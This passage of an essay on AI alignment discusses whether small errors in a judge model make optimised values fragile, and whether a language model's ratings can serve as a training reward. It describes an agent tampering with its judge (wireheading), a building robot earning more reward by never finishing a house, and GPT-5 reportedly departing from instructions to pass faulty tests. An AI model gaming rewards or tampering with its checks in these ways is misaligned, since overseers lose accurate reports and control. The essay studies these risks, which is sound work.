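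Part of the answer depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x and J(x) the judge's score for it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e. If a is the outcome with the highest score and b is the outcome that is really best, then

U(a) ≥ J(a) − e ≥ J(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e.

If a judge scores outcomes from 0 to 100 and is never wrong by more than 3 points, the outcome it scores highest is at most 6 points worse than the best available one, however powerful the optimiser. If a judge of room temperatures rated 22°C above 21°C but was otherwise right, the house would be a little too warm and nothing worse would happen.

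So value is not fragile when the errors are small everywhere. Yudkowsky's example instead involves a small change to the text of a definition, which can change some scores enormously. For example, deleting the word "conscious" from a definition of happiness lets in futures with no conscious beings. A judge's good record in ordinary cases shows that its errors are small in those cases, but sets no limit on them elsewhere.

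Carlsmith then applies the argument to people, since nothing in it is specific to AI. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness, while negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but the classical utilitarian's ideal future is full of bliss and the negative utilitarian's may be empty. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly everything of value.

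Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that slightly changed their outlook. Carlsmith stresses that this is not Yudkowsky's view. He himself expects that a great many people would create a future much better than a worthless one. Yudkowsky's defenders could say that most people would come to agree if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

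He suggests that if small differences between people are not fatal, that may be a clue about which differences between people and AI systems would be fatal. The clue is limited because no person has ever had the power to rearrange the universe to suit one set of values, so we have only seen how people with different values behave when others can stop them.

### Using a language model as the reward

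In the discussion of his post, Barnett suggested that developers could ask a future model whether the results of an agent's work were good, and use the answers as rewards in training. He thought this general strategy would more likely than not work to his own satisfaction. But he conceded a good part of what Soares had said by assuming that someone would also find a way to make the agent adopt the intended goal, and by granting that a human-level specification might have "weird bugs" if an AI optimised it to the extreme.

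Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, asked what goal such an agent would learn. It might aim for outcomes that the judge rates as good, which would give it a reason to tamper with the judge. Or it might aim for outcomes that the judge would rate as good when working normally. If an agent with this second goal came across a harmful text to which the judge, working normally, happened to give a top score, it would repeat the text, while an agent that aimed for good outcomes would not. All three goals earn the same rewards as long as the agent cannot tamper with the judge and finds no such text, so nobody could tell from the rewards alone which goal it had learnt.

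*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* invites readers to write the code for a reward function that would give an AI the overall goal of supporting human well-being, and promises to explain how an AI could exploit whatever they write. Barnett's proposal amounts to one line of code that calls a language model. It avoids the crude omissions in the son's wish, but the paper also counts wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward, as a dangerous exploit. A wiser judge does not prevent wireheading, because the AI would bypass the judge.

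Even an accurate judge can give misleading rewards if the designers confuse how good a situation is now with how good it is likely to become. Suppose a judge rates an almost finished house at 99 out of 100, mainly because somebody will soon live in it. If a building robot receives this rating as a reward every day until it finishes the house, and then a single reward of 100, it will get more reward by never finishing.

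Experiments with newer models than GPT-4 lend some support to both sides. Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write short fiction using a language model's comparisons, and readers thought the stories improved. This suggests that a model's judgements can be a useful reward for something nobody can define. But absolute scores were a less reliable guide than comparisons. Stories are also an easy case in one respect, since the judge can read the whole story.

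A year after his post, Barnett restated his main point as a claim about behaviour. He wrote that people around 2015 had expected AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its logical extreme, but that language models usually act as the user intended. The impossible programming tasks of Zhong and colleagues are a partial counterexample, because GPT-5 often disobeyed its instructions and departed from the written task to pass the faulty tests.

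The instructions stated the goal in plain words, so this was not a failure to specify it. Language models that reviewed such solutions recognised many of the exploits, so models can often identify a violation that other models commit. This is a small-scale example of the gap between knowing and caring. However, GPT-5 exploited the tests far less often when it could stop and ask for help, which suggests it was not rigidly pursuing a score.

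How reliable the judge has to be also depends on what the AI can do, as the AI researcher David Krueger pointed out in the discussion. An AI whose values differ slightly from a person's might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot, because the robot has many more ways to act on the difference.

The method of search also affects how likely an optimiser is to exploit a judge's mistakes. In a related argument, one participant noted that modern image generators produce convincing faces without searching for the image that scores highest as a face. They imitate typical faces, so they stay close to the cases on which their training was reliable. Similarly, an AI that drafts ordinary plans and has a judge pick the best of eight applies only 3 bits of selection, compared with about 33 bits for the best of ten billion, so it has little chance of finding the judge's worst mistakes.
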